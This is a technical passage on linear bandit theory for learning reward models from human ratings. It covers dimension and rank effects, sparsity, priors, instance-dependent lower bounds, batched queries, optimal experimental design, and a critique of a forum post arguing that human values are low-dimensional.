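The d in these bounds is the rank of the set of feature vectors, which can be smaller than the number of features. Suppose the toy example had a third feature, equal to correctness plus brevity. The feature vectors would have three entries but lie in a plane, so two weights would determine every expected reward. In general, if the feature vectors have rank r, each can be written as x = Uz, where z has r entries. Since ⟨x, θ⟩ = ⟨z, U'θ⟩, the learner has only r weights to find. Embeddings with 4,096 coordinates and rank 200 therefore give a 200-dimensional problem, provided their components in the other 3,896 directions are exactly zero.

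If those directions are only nearly empty, the determinant of V gives a better count than the rank. The bound on the elliptical potential assumed the worst case, in which V grows equally in all d directions. Suppose instead that the squared i-th coordinate of every action is at most 2^(−i), and that V starts as the identity matrix. Then the logarithm of its determinant after T rounds is at most

Σ log(1 + T/2^i).

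For T = 1,000,000, the sum is about 133 regardless of d, compared with a worst case of about 921 for d = 100 and 22,500 for d = 4,096. The size β of the confidence ellipsoid depends on the same logarithm, so both factors of √d shrink.

This is compatible with the result of Zhang and colleagues that a long thin ellipsoid is as hard as a ball, because they fix how much the best action's reward exceeds the centre's, which allows θ to be very large in a thin direction. The determinant argument helps only if θ has bounded length, so that a thin direction has little effect on the reward. The limit of 2^(−i) must also hold for every available action, not just on average, because a learner that searches for high rewards may pick the unusual responses that extend far in a thin direction.

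#### Sparse parameters

θ may also be sparse, meaning that only s of its d weights are nonzero. In ordinary regression, sparsity reduces the error from about √(d/T) to about √(s log(d)/T). In a bandit, sparsity alone is not enough for a similar improvement. With the d orthogonal actions, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(dT), even when θ has only one nonzero weight.

Random features can solve this problem. Li, Yang and Narisetty (2020), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm for High-Dimensional Contextual Linear Bandit*, assume that the features of the available actions vary at random in all directions, so that even a learner that always plays the apparently best action keeps collecting varied data. They also use a margin condition: the probability that the best action beats the next best by less than h is at most proportional to h^α. With α between 0 and 1, and treating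 s as a constant, their lower bound is of order

(log d)^((1+α)/2) · T^((1−α)/2) + log T,

and their algorithm matches it up to a logarithm of T. With α = 0, which puts no restriction on close calls, this is √(T log d), so log d has taken the place of a power of d. With α = 1 it is only log d + log T.

Liu and Song (2025), in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Algorithms for High-Dimensional Stochastic Linear Bandits*, derive how regret depends on s in a related problem where each action has its own sparse weights. With random features and a margin condition with α = 1, the lowest possible worst-case regret is of order s(log d + log T), up to a factor of log s. For s = 10, d = 4,096 and T = 1,000,000, this is about 220, compared with 4.1 million for d√T. Liu and Song cite a result that under similar conditions without sparsity, the best rate is d log T, or about 57,000. Ignoring constants, the margin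 condition and random features therefore account for a factor of about 70, and sparsity for a further factor of about 250.

#### An informative prior

A developer who has already trained one reward model starts with some idea of θ. One might hope that this removes part of the dimension factor, but mostly it shortens the early phase. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, analyse Thompson sampling, an algorithm that draws a θ at random from its current beliefs in each round and plays the action that would be best for it. With a Gaussian prior that has covariance matrix Σ₀, and actions of length at most 1, they show that the regret averaged over the prior is at most of order

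σd√T + d√tr(Σ₀),

up to logarithms. Here tr(Σ₀) is the sum of the prior variances, so its square root is the typical distance of θ from the prior mean.

With d = 100, T = 1,000,000 and σ = 1, the first term is 100,000. The second is 1,000 if θ is typically 10 units from the prior mean, and 100 if it is typically 1 unit away. Moving the prior mean ten times closer to θ therefore lowers the total only from 101,000 to 100,100. Earlier bounds multiplied the two effects, which made the prior look far more important in the long run.

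A precise enough prior reduces the first term. In the theorem of Zhu and colleagues, that term contains the factor √log(1 + vT/(dσ²)), where v is the largest prior variance in any direction. The factor becomes small only when the prior standard deviation is well below σ√(d/T), which is 0.01 in this example. An estimate from all T rounds has about that precision, so the developer would need to know almost as much at the start as they could learn from the whole run. However, if the prior fixes θ completely outside an r-dimensional subspace, r replaces d, for the same reason as with features of rank r.

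#### Noise that vanishes near the optimum

All the lower bounds for linear rewards so far assume that the noise is the same size for every action. Lumbreras and Tomamichel (2024), in *Linear bandits with polylogarithmic minimax regret*, drop this assumption. In their model, the actions and θ lie on the unit sphere, and the noise variance for action x is at most 1 − ⟨θ, x⟩², which falls to zero at the best action. The model comes from quantum physics, where a measurement aligned with an unknown pure state has only one possible outcome. Their algorithm has regret of order d⁴(log T)³, with no factor of √T. They also show that if the noise is constant, regret on the same sphere is at least of order σd√T.

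The usual proofs fail here because they need two nearby values of θ that produce almost the same data. When the noise vanishes near the best action, the learner can detect even a tiny difference in expected reward there, so it can explore with little regret. In a two-dimensional simulation, Lumbreras and Tomamichel found that their algorithm's regret grew roughly like (log T)², while a standard confidence-ellipsoid algorithm's grew like √(T log T).

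The guarantee is less useful in high dimensions because its dimension factor is d⁴ instead of d. For d = 100, and ignoring constants, d⁴(log T)³ is smaller than d√T only when T is above about 10²². The noise assumption is also hard to meet with human feedback, because raters would have to agree almost perfectly about responses close to the best one. In practice, two people may well disagree about which of two excellent answers deserves the higher score.

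### The conjecture that human values are low-dimensional

The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* applies this kind of reasoning to human values. It conjectures that an AI system can learn human values only because evolution compressed motivation into a few narrow channels, so that small genetic changes could alter behaviour. If so, the apparent inconsistency of human values could be a side effect of this compression, and a good sign that they can be learned.

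The post supports this with a formula by Abbeel and Ng for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward function from expert demonstrations. The number of demonstrations required grows slightly faster than the number of features, k. With a horizon of about 100 steps, a tolerance of 10% and 95% confidence, k = 1,000 requires about 20 billion demonstrations, and k = 10 requires about 1/200 as many. The author concludes that learning would be hopeless with 1,000 features but might be feasible with 10.

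But Abbeel and Ng's formula gives a number of demonstrations that is sufficient, so it can't show that a learner would fail with fewer. The conclusion needs a lower bound for the same problem, and the post doesn't give one. The figure of 20 billion also depends heavily on the horizon. With about 10 steps instead of 100, the same formula gives about 200 million.

The commenters' objections are mostly about what k measures. The author and one commenter cite studies in which a few directions inside a language model account for much of its learned preferences or its misaligned behaviour. Another commenter replies that such a direction relies on everything the model already knows about goodness. A model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien with one number. In a linear reward model, d counts the weights that remain to be learned once the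 features exist, and learning the features takes additional data. The author accepts that each dimension may take a long description, though not an arbitrarily long one. The same commenter doubts that the genetic bottleneck adds anything to the argument, since people's values also depend on a lifetime of complicated experience, and any effective learning algorithm already favours simple solutions.

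The post proposes asking people to make N pairwise comparisons of value-related options, fitting a model to their answers, and testing how well it predicts further answers. If k is about 10, the model's accuracy should level off at around N = 150. That would be evidence that a handful of weights is enough for the questions in the test. But accuracy could also level off because the questions differ in only ten or so directions, which is the rank effect again. A convincing test would therefore need questions chosen so that many different features could change the answers.

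## Lower bounds that depend on the particular problem

A developer has only one θ to learn. On a fixed problem with finitely many actions, a good learner's regret eventually grows like log T instead of √T. Lattimore and Szepesvári found the constant in front of log T, which depends on θ and the set of actions.

### What a consistent policy has to find out

The bound applies to consistent policies, whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every problem. This condition excludes the learner that always picks C in the toy example and any algorithm whose regret grows like √T on even one problem.

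When θ = (2, 1), a consistent learner queries C in nearly every round, so it soon knows that θ₁ + θ₂ is close to 3. Ratings of C contain no information about how that total divides between the two features. If θ were (3, 0), A would be as good as C, and if θ₂ were slightly negative with the same total, A would be the best action. To rule out that possibility, the learner has to query A or B. The mean rating of A is 2 under θ = (2, 1) and 3 under θ = (3, 0), so each query of A adds 1/2 to the KL divergence between the two models.

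The total divergence has to reach about log T. Suppose it reached only a · log T, with a below 1. The policy can fail by playing C in fewer than half of the rounds when θ is true, or in more than half when the rival is true. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the probabilities of these two failures add up to at least ½T^(−a). Either failure adds regret proportional to T, so the regret on at least one of the two problems is of order T^(1−a) or more. This contradicts consistency, because a consistent policy's regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T.

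The learner therefore needs about 2 log T queries of A, which add 2 log T to the regret, or about 28 for T = 1,000,000. Queries of B are just as informative but add twice as much regret. The queries of A also show that B isn't the best action, since making B the best would require an even larger change in θ. With three unrelated actions and the same gaps, the regret would be 3 log T.

The general argument has the same form. Let x* be the best action, which Lattimore and Szepesvári assume to be unique, and let x be another action with gap Δ. The noise has variance 1, and V is now the expected design matrix, which determines the KL divergence between θ and any rival. Among all the rivals that make x as good as x*, the one hardest to tell apart from θ has a divergence of

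Δ² / (2 (x − x*)'V⁻¹(x − x*)).

It differs from θ along V⁻¹(x − x*), a direction that leans towards the poorly covered parts of feature space. Setting this divergence to at least log T gives an upper limit on the variance of the estimated gap. The learner plays x* in almost every round, so x* adds almost nothing to that variance, and in the limit the condition becomes

log T · x'V⁻¹x ≤ Δ²/2.

The learner must estimate the reward of x precisely enough that the gap is at least √(2 log T) standard deviations wide, or about 5.3 for T = 1,000,000. It needs this much precision because wrongly dismissing x may lose reward in all the remaining rounds, so the chance of that error has to be about 1/T.

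The full proof is longer because V changes with T, and so does the closest rival, whereas consistency only restricts regret on each fixed θ'. Lattimore and Szepesvári therefore build a fixed rival from the limiting shape of V⁻¹. They also show that if V never becomes invertible, the learner's regret grows in proportion to T on some problem.

### The cheapest way to satisfy the condition

The learner can usually meet the information condition in many ways, and the lower bound is the cost of the cheapest one. Suppose it queries each action x about α_x log T times. It should choose the numbers α_x to

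minimise Σ α_x Δ_x, subject to x'H⁻¹x ≤ Δ_x²/2 for every suboptimal x,

where H = Σ α_x xx'. The objective is the regret from these queries, divided by log T. The constraints are the information conditions, one for each action that the learner has to rule out. The best action has a gap of zero, so the learner can query it as often as it likes for free. Call the minimum c(θ). As T grows, the regret of every consistent policy divided by log T must end up at c(θ) or above. Noise with variance σ² multiplies c(θ) by σ².

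This is a special case of an older result by Graves and Lai, which covers any known relation between the actions' rewards. *Multimodal Bandits* (2025) applies that result to rewards with several peaks and describes the general problem as a semi-infinite linear program. Such a program has finitely many unknowns but potentially infinitely many constraints, here because the learner has to rule out every rival. Linearity reduces the constraints to one per action.

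With d orthogonal actions, H is diagonal and x'H⁻¹x is just 1/α_x. Each suboptimal action then needs α_x = 2/Δ_x², at a cost of 2/Δ_x, so

c(θ) = Σ 2/Δ_x,

the bound that Lai and Robbins proved for unrelated actions in 1985. For d = 100 and gaps of 0.1, c(θ) is 99 × 20 = 1,980, which comes to a regret of about 27,000 over a million rounds.

### A bad action that is worth querying

Lattimore and Szepesvári give an example with three actions in two dimensions. The parameter θ is (1, 0), and the actions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1 − ε, 2ε). The first action is the best, with a mean reward of 1. The second has a mean reward of 0, so its gap is 1, while the third has a gap of only ε. With ε = 0.01, the third action is (0.99, 0.02).

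Playing the first action reveals θ₁ but nothing about θ₂. The third action would be the best if θ₂ were above ½, so the learner has to distinguish θ₂ = 0 from values above ½. Playing the second action measures θ₂ directly. Each such query adds (½)²/2 = 1/8 to the KL divergence and 1 to the regret, so the learner needs 8 log T queries, for a total regret of 8 log T.

Each query of the third action adds only 0.01 to the regret, but θ₂ has little effect on its reward. The mean reward differs by just 0.01 between the two hypotheses, so each query adds 0.00005 to the divergence. The learner would need 20,000 log T such queries, for a total regret of 200 log T. The second action, though clearly suboptimal, therefore provides 25 times as much information per unit of regret. Over a million rounds, the plan with the least regret incurs about 110, while relying on the third action incurs about 2,800.

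In the paper, the third action is (1 − ε, αε) for any α > 1. The same calculation gives a regret of 2α² log T for learning from the second action and (2/ε) log T for learning from the third, which match the paper's constants. Learning from the second action therefore incurs less regret when α²ε < 1. Removing that action makes the problem much harder, even though nobody would choose it for its reward.

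### Why optimism and Thompson sampling stop too early

The confidence-ellipsoid algorithm plays the action x with the highest optimistic value, which is its estimated reward plus √(β · x'V⁻¹x). For a finite set of actions, Lattimore and Szepesvári show that a β of about 2 log T is enough in the long run. After n queries of the second action, its optimistic value is about √(2 log T/n), which drops below 1 once n exceeds about 2 log T. The learner is then confident that the second action isn't the best and stops querying it.

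But it needs 8 log T direct ratings of θ₂, or the equivalent, to rule out the third action. The learner gets the missing 6 log T by querying the third action, whose optimistic value is still above 1. Each of those queries gives only as much information about θ₂ as 0.0004 direct ratings, so the learner makes 15,000 log T of them and loses 150 log T. By this rough calculation, its total regret is about 152 log T, or 19 times the minimum. A wider ellipsoid doesn't help, because doubling β makes the learner query the second action twice as often but also doubles the information needed to lower the third action's optimistic value.

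The ratio to the minimum grows without limit as ε approaches zero. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove a general version of this result for every optimistic algorithm whose confidence set contains θ with probability 1 − O(1/T) and fits inside an ellipsoid with β proportional to log T.

Their argument about Thompson sampling is only a sketch, but the mechanism is similar. The algorithm chooses the second action only when it draws a θ₂ above about 1. If it draws from a Gaussian around the current estimate with covariance V⁻¹, the chance of such a draw falls to about 1/T after 2 log T queries, which is also when the optimistic learner stops. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos had proved in *Thompson Sampling* (2012) that the algorithm attains the asymptotic bound for ordinary bandits with yes-or-no rewards, so the failure here is due to the linear structure. When actions are unrelated, querying one that is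 almost certainly bad gives no information about the others, so stopping early is correct.

Optimistic algorithms can also do poorly when feedback is more detailed. Wagenmaker and colleagues consider actions that consist of several items, where the learner sees a separate noisy reading for each item chosen. They construct problems with about m items on which an optimistic algorithm's regret is at least of order (m/ε) log T. Their algorithm, which plans its queries in advance, has regret at most of order (√m/ε²) log T. For a fixed ε and large m, the optimistic algorithm's regret is larger by a factor of about √m.

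### Algorithms that attain the bound

Lattimore and Szepesvári's algorithm works in phases. It first picks d actions from which every other action can be built with coefficients between −1 and 1 (a barycentric spanner), and queries each about √(log T) times. It then estimates the gaps, solves the optimisation problem as if the estimates were correct, and carries out the resulting plan. If later ratings contradict the estimates, it discards all its data and treats the actions as unrelated. Its regret matches c(θ) log T in the limit, but Lattimore and Szepesvári call the strategy "extraordinarily naive". At T = 1,000,000, the first phase makes four queries per chosen action, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.5 on each of those rewards. A plan based on such estimates is almost arbitrary when the true gap is 0.01.

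*Adaptive Exploration in Linear Contextual Bandit* (Hao, Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2020) replaces the phases with continual updates. In every round, the algorithm checks whether its predictions are precise enough for the estimated gaps. If they are, it plays the action that looks best. Otherwise, it recomputes the plan and queries the action furthest behind its target, with some forced queries of neglected actions as a safeguard. This algorithm also attains the bound if the optimal plan is unique.

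Hao and colleagues tested it against an optimistic algorithm, LinUCB, on the three-action example with (1 − u, 5u) as the third action, for u = 0.1 and u = 0.2. LinUCB had clearly higher regret. They say this is because LinUCB abandons the second action too early, but that explanation doesn't fit these values of u. With α = 5, learning from the second action adds less regret than learning from the third only when u is below 1/25 = 0.04. At u = 0.1, it would add 50 log T, compared with 20 log T for the third action. LinUCB's wider margin of error could be part of the reason for its higher regret.

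#### Changing prompts

Hao and colleagues also extend the lower bound to a finite number of contexts, such as types of prompt, each with its own set of actions. A query made in one context counts towards the information needed in all of them. If the best actions across contexts span the feature space, playing them gives the learner all the information it needs, so c(θ) is zero. LinUCB's regret then stays bounded however long it runs. An assistant that answers sufficiently varied prompts may therefore need very little deliberate exploration.

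The constant c(θ) doesn't depend on how common each context is, which makes it misleading when some contexts are rare. In one of Hao and colleagues' experiments, θ = (1, 0) and the actions in 99% of rounds are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.9, 0.5). In the other 1%, the best action is (0, 1), which measures θ₂ without adding regret, so c(θ) is zero. But to rule out (0.9, 0.5), the learner needs about 50 log T direct measurements of θ₂, and it doesn't get that many from the rare context until T is about 55,000. Their algorithm and LinUCB performed almost identically in this experiment.

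#### Queries in batches

The algorithms so far may change their plan after every rating, but developers usually send out labelling work in large batches. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (Ren, Jin and Xu, 2024) shows that three batches are enough to attain c(θ) log T as T grows, and that no algorithm can attain it with fewer than three on average. In the paper's algorithm, the first batch spreads queries over the whole feature space to estimate the gaps. The second follows the plan computed from those estimates and adds some further evenly spread queries. If the combined results pass a test, the third batch uses only the action that looks best. Otherwise, further batches gradually eliminate the weaker actions.

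The same algorithm also has worst-case regret of order √(dT), up to logarithms, using on the order of log log T batches. In theory, batching therefore adds little regret, at least when the set of actions stays fixed.

### What the limit leaves out

None of these results guarantees that c(θ) log T is useful for a realistic T. In the three-action example with ε = 0.01, a learner that always played the third action would have a regret of 0.01T. This is less than 8 log T until T reaches about 7,000, so until then the asymptotically optimal plan is worse than always playing a suboptimal action.

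In *Crush Optimism with Pessimism*, Jun and Zhang (2020) make this point with an oracle that knows θ and follows the optimal plan exactly. With α = 100 and ε = 0.00001, the plan requires 20,000 log T queries of the second action, so the oracle plays only that action for about 250,000 rounds and loses 1 each round. Playing the third action throughout would have lost 2.5 in total. For any given T, some choice of α and ε makes the oracle's regret proportional to T, while optimistic algorithms keep their worst-case guarantee of order √T. Jun and Zhang also note that the algorithm of Hao and colleagues did worse than the optimistic one for roughly the first 2,000 rounds of the three-action experiment.

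If an algorithm is forced to query each of 2^d actions even once, those queries add more regret than the log T term in any practical run. An algorithm can avoid this by forcing queries of only the d actions in a barycentric spanner. Jun and Zhang remove forced queries altogether when the learner has a finite list of candidate reward functions. Their algorithm's regret is within a constant factor of the asymptotic bound, plus a term of order log log T and a constant. They also prove that a log log T term is unavoidable on some problems.

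The lower bound also demands too much at finite T. Go back to the toy example and take θ' = (4, −1) as the rival, so that A beats C by 1. If R and R' are the learner's regrets on the two problems, the derivation above requires a KL divergence of only

log(T / (4(R + R'))).

For T = 1,000,000 and R + R' = 100 this is 7.8, while log T is 13.8. The difference becomes negligible relative to log T only when T is enormous. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, measured the discrepancy on bandit problems built from published data such as movie ratings. Algorithms that are provably optimal in the limit had regret below c(θ) log T at every horizon he tested. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns only the limit, but it shows that c(θ) log T is not a lower bound on regret for runs of ordinary length.

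### The dimension and the smallest gap

The dimension d doesn't appear explicitly in c(θ), but it limits how large c(θ) can be. With a well-chosen spread of n queries, the prediction variance of every action is at most d/n. To rule out actions with gaps of about g, the learner therefore needs about 2d log T/g² queries. If it has already eliminated the actions with much larger gaps, each query costs at most a few times g, so the stage costs on the order of d log T/g. The learner then halves g and repeats. Each stage costs twice as much as the one before, so the last stage, where g is close to the smallest gap Δ_min, accounts for about half of the total. This gives

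c(θ) ≤ constant × d/Δ_min.

Ren and colleagues prove a finite-time version, with regret of order d log(KT)/Δ_min for K actions. K appears only inside the logarithm, whereas the sum of 2/Δ for K unrelated actions can grow in proportion to K.

When the actions are orthogonal and every suboptimal action has gap Δ, c(θ) is 2(d − 1)/Δ, so the d/Δ_min upper bound is correct up to a constant factor. In other problems the bound can be far too high, as in the three-action example, where d/Δ_min is 200 but c(θ) is 8.

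The dimension d matters more at finite T than the limit suggests. Lattimore and Szepesvári reduce the width β of the confidence ellipsoid from about 2d log T to about 2 log T plus an unspecified constant times d log(d log T). The second term becomes negligible relative to the first as T grows, but for d = 100 and T = 1,000,000, the first term is about 30 and the second is about 720 times the constant. Unless the constant is very small, the second term makes up most of the total at this T.

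Small gaps also delay the benefit of the logarithmic rate. Ignoring constants, d log T/Δ_min is smaller than the worst-case rate d√T only once √T/log T exceeds 1/Δ_min. That takes about 2 million rounds when the smallest gap is 0.01 and about 390 million when it is 0.001. A language model can produce many responses of nearly equal quality, so its smallest gap may be tiny.

### Curved sets of actions

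On a ball or an ellipsoid, some actions are arbitrarily close to the best one, so there is no smallest positive gap. The upper bound d/Δ_min is therefore infinite, and no algorithm achieves regret of order log T on all problems. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for ellipsoids, there are problems near every θ with regret of order dσ√T.

*Tangential Randomization in Linear Bandits (TRAiL)* (2024) derives a √T lower bound for a broader class of curved sets, using a trade-off between regret and information similar to the one Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis used on the sphere. On the unit ball with ‖θ‖ = 1, an algorithm gains at most 2 units of information about directions perpendicular to the best action per unit of regret.

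Suppose a learner in two dimensions had a regret of only 14, which is about log T for a million rounds. It would have at most 28 units of information about the direction perpendicular to the best action, so the squared error of its estimate would typically be at least about 1/28. The resulting mistakes would add about 1/56 to the regret per round, or roughly 18,000 over a million rounds, which contradicts a regret of 14.

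This argument fails with finitely many actions, because a small error in θ̂ usually doesn't change which action looks best. Once the learner has identified the best action, playing it adds no regret, even if the estimate of θ is still imprecise.

*Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* (2026) shows that curvature can help an optimistic algorithm whose confidence ellipsoid is too narrow to contain θ reliably. On the unit ball, small changes in the estimate keep moving LinUCB's chosen action around the sphere, so it still collects information in every direction, in an amount that grows at least like √t after t rounds. Its regret therefore grows more slowly than T. On a two-dimensional polygon, LinUCB with a sufficiently narrow ellipsoid can settle on the wrong corner and incur regret proportional to T, with a probability that doesn't shrink as T grows.

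## How many queries a reliable linear reward model needs

In paid labelling, the number of queries N matters more than the regret incurred while querying. The aim is to recommend an action whose simple regret is at most a tolerance ε. Regret bounds of order d√T imply bounds on N, but the most obvious conversion gives a lower bound that is too small by a factor of 1/ε.

### From regret to a number of queries

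The upper bound on regret converts easily into an upper bound on the number of queries. Shamir (2014) points out in *On the Complexity of Bandit Linear Optimization* that a learner with regret R after T rounds can recommend the average of its actions, which has expected simple regret at most R/T. (If the set of actions is finite, the learner can instead pick one of its past actions at random.) An algorithm with regret of order d√T therefore reaches a simple regret of order d/√T, so N of order d²/ε² is enough.

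The lower bound takes more work, because a learner that only cares about its final recommendation may deliberately query terrible actions. Its regret can be high even if N is small. To get around this, suppose that the actions form the unit ball, the noise has variance 1, and N queries are enough to bring the expected simple regret down to ε for every θ of length at most 1. We can build a bandit algorithm from this learner: it makes its N queries and then plays the recommended action until round T. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so each query loses at most 2, and each later round loses at most ε on average. The textbook's theorem provides a θ on which every algorithm loses at least d√T/(16√3), so

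d√T/(16√3) ≤ 2N + εT.

We are free to choose T. The choice that gives the largest bound is T = d²/(3,072ε²), and the inequality becomes

N ≥ d²/(6,144ε).

(If N exceeds this T, it exceeds the bound too.)

This has ε where the upper bound has ε², because a loss of 2 per query is far too pessimistic. On the textbook's hard problems, θ shrinks as T grows, and every action loses at most about 0.29d/√T. For the T chosen here, θ has length 8ε, so a query loses at most 16ε. Putting 16ε in place of 2 gives

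N ≥ d²/(49,152ε²),

which scales in the same way as the upper bound. For noise with variance σ², both lower bounds grow by a factor of σ². With d = 100 and ε = 0.001, the first bound is about 1,600 queries and the second about 200,000.

### Long and short parameters

The rate d²/ε is correct when θ has length 1, while d²/ε² is correct when the length of θ is close to ε.

Consider again a learner on the unit ball that spreads its queries evenly over the d coordinate axes and then commits. By the earlier calculation, N queries leave a squared error in θ̂ of about d²σ²/N, which gives

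loss ≈ d²σ²/(2‖θ‖N).

Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound of twice this size, plus a term that becomes negligible once N is large enough. With ‖θ‖ = 1, the learner needs N of order d²/ε. A shorter θ reduces the loss from a given angle between θ̂ and θ, but it also makes the angle larger. The second effect is stronger, so the required N rises as θ gets shorter, until ‖θ‖ is close to ε. When ‖θ‖ is below ε, the learner needs no queries, because it can recommend the centre of the ball and lose only ‖θ‖.

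Calculating the angle directly for d = 100 and σ = 1 shows how the two rates differ. If ‖θ‖ = 1, about 43,000 evenly spread queries bring the loss down to 0.1, and 490,000 bring it down to 0.01. If the learner must reach the target loss ε for every length of θ, it needs about 90,000 queries for a loss of 0.1 and 9 million for 0.01. The hardest length is about 2.6ε. Reducing the target loss tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many queries when the signal is known to be strong, and a hundred times as many when it may be weak.

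No cleverer choice of queries removes this dependence on the length of θ. The regret bound of Zhang and colleagues applies to parameters of any given length, and a query on such a problem loses at most 2‖θ‖. The same conversion as before gives

N ≥ σ²d²/(2,048‖θ‖ε)

for some θ of that length, provided the length is at least 8ε. (Strictly, the problem has d + 2 dimensions.)

The constants in these lower bounds are tiny. For d = 100, ε = 0.1 and σ = 1, converting the textbook's theorem proves that a learner needs at least 20 queries, and converting the result from Zhang and colleagues raises this to 61. Even without noise, a learner needs about 100 queries to span the feature space. The evenly spread learner needs 90,000, but no result here rules out a learner that needs far fewer. The scaling does carry over to other problems. Twice as many features require about four times as many queries,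 and half the tolerance requires two to four times as many, depending on the length of θ.

### A proof without regret

Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, obtain the rate d²/ε² directly. In their problem, the actions are the points of the unit sphere, and querying an action x returns yes with probability ½ + ⟨θ, x⟩ and no otherwise. The learner may adapt its queries to earlier answers and stop at any time. If its budget is below a constant times d²/ε² queries, then for some θ it has at least a 10% chance of either exceeding the budget or recommending an action more than ε worse than the best one.

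Their proof uses the recommended action to estimate θ. An action that loses at most ε lies within a squared distance of 2ε/‖θ‖ from the best one. As before, only the signs of θ's coordinates are unknown in the hard problems, so a near-optimal action would determine θ to within √(8‖θ‖ε). But each query gives only limited information about all d signs together, and after K ≥ d² queries the expected squared error of any estimate is at least 0.00059d²/K for some θ. If K were much smaller than d²/ε², the recommended action would give a more accurate estimate than this bound allows.

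The constant in the proof is about 4 × 10⁻⁹, so with d = 100 and ε = 0.1 the lower bound is 0.004 queries. The theorem also assumes a budget of at least d² queries, so it rules out no budget unless ε is below about 0.00006. It confirms how N scales but doesn't show how large N must be.

Wagenmaker and colleagues extend the lower bound to order d²H²/ε² episodes for H-step tasks in which the features also determine how actions change the state. The bound holds even if the learner knows the rewards, because it must still learn how its actions affect the state.

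#### When d/ε² is enough

Shamir shows that only on the order of d/ε² queries are needed when the noise shrinks in proportion to the action. A simple argument suggests the same number. If each rater gave a complete, noisy list of weights, the learner would need on the order of 1/ε² lists. A rating is one number instead of d, so d times as many ratings should give the same information. The noise shrinks in this way if, for instance, every rater has a private list of weights w and reports ⟨x, w⟩ exactly. The learner can then query random corners of a small hypercube around the origin and average the answers after rescaling them. If the mean squared length of w is at most c², the expected loss is at most 2c√(d/N), so 4c²d/ε² queries are enough. That is 40,000 for d = 100, c = 1 and ε = 0.1.

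The saving depends on querying actions near the origin, where the noise is small. When Shamir moves the unit ball so that its centre is at distance 2 from the origin, the number of queries needed returns to order d²/ε². The number is also of this order when the noise has a fixed size, as in the rating model used here. Raters produce fixed-size noise if their ratings vary as much for a dull response as for a striking one.

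### What has to be accurate

A low simple regret on the unit ball is only one possible meaning of "reliable". The weakest standard is a low average error on the actions that the raters saw. For queries fixed in advance, the expected squared error over these actions is σ²d/N, so for a typical error of ε the learner needs

N = σ²d/ε².

With d = 100, ε = 0.1 and σ = 1, this is 10,000 queries. About 14,000 queries achieve the same error with 95% confidence, by a concentration inequality that Zhang and colleagues use. These numbers are the same for every choice of queries that spans the feature space, so a developer could put nearly all the queries in one small region of that space and still report an average error of 0.1.

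#### A list of actions and the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

A stricter standard requires prediction errors below ε for all K listed actions. Under this standard, the choice of queries matters. Let π(x) be the share of queries for action x, and let Λ = Σ π(x)xx' be the design matrix per query. After N queries, the prediction variance for x is σ²x'Λ⁻¹x/N. The G-optimal design is the allocation π that minimizes the largest of these variances.

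Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that this smallest maximum is d for any set of actions that spans all d dimensions. *Minimax Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2021) states their theorem as follows: an allocation over such a set is G-optimal exactly when the largest value of x'Λ⁻¹x is d, and also exactly when it maximises the determinant of Λ.

The average of x'Λ⁻¹x under π is the trace of Λ⁻¹Λ, which is d, so its maximum over actions is at least d. Moving a small share s of the queries to an action x changes the log determinant of Λ by about s(x'Λ⁻¹x − d). If π maximizes the determinant, no such move can increase it, so x'Λ⁻¹x is at most d for every action.

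In the toy example with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1), the G-optimal design gives each action a third of the queries, and x'Λ⁻¹x is 2 for all three. Suppose instead that 98% of the queries go to C and 1% each to A and B. The value then falls to about 1 for C but rises to about 50 for A and B. The developer would need about 25 times as many ratings to predict the reward of A as precisely as under the G-optimal design.

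The Frank–Wolfe method can find the design by repeatedly moving some weight to the action with the largest variance. Scheid and colleagues use this method to select responses for labelling before they collect any feedback. At least one optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different actions, or 5,050 for d = 100. The design gives each action a fractional share of the queries, so these shares must be converted to whole numbers. Finding the best whole-number allocation is NP-hard, but good rounding procedures lose little once N is well above d.

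With a G-optimal design, the variance of every prediction is at most σ²d/N. If the noise is Gaussian, a given prediction has an error above ε with probability at most 2exp(−ε²N/(2σ²d)). Adding up these probabilities over K actions and keeping the total below δ requires

N = 2σ²d log(2K/δ)/ε².

For K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 210,000 queries in the running example. The count grows slowly with the length of the list, so a million prompts with 16 responses each need about 410,000. Even when all errors are below ε, the learner can lose up to 2ε, because it may overestimate the action it picks by ε and underestimate the best one by ε. Guaranteeing a loss of at most ε with this argument takes four times as many queries, or about 850,000 for K = 1,000.

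#### Every direction

If an optimiser may search for responses that are on no list, the developer may want accurate predictions for all actions of length up to 1. The largest prediction error on the unit ball equals the length of θ̂ − θ, which is about dσ/√N when the queries are evenly spread. Bringing that length down to ε takes

N = σ²d²/ε²,

or 1,000,000 queries in the example. The formula for listed actions reaches the same number when K is about 10²⁰. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows that many strings of only five words, so for free text the every-direction count is the relevant one. It is also the smaller of the two from that point on.

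On the ball, this standard is stricter than requiring low simple regret. The learner that spreads its queries evenly needed only 90,000 of them to keep its loss below 0.1, because the ball is curved and a small error in direction therefore causes very little loss.

### Finding the single best action

A developer could also ask for the best action itself, rather than one that is nearly as good. For this problem, Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014), in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, divide the space of possible parameters into cones, each containing the parameters for which a particular action is best. The learner can stop once its confidence region for θ fits inside one cone. It therefore needs a precise estimate only in the directions that lead to the cone's nearest boundaries.

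With x* again the best action, the variance of another action's estimated gap after N queries is σ²(x* − x)'Λ⁻¹(x* − x)/N. The difficulty of the problem is

ψ = min over π of max over x ≠ x* of (x* − x)'Λ⁻¹(x* − x)/Δ²,

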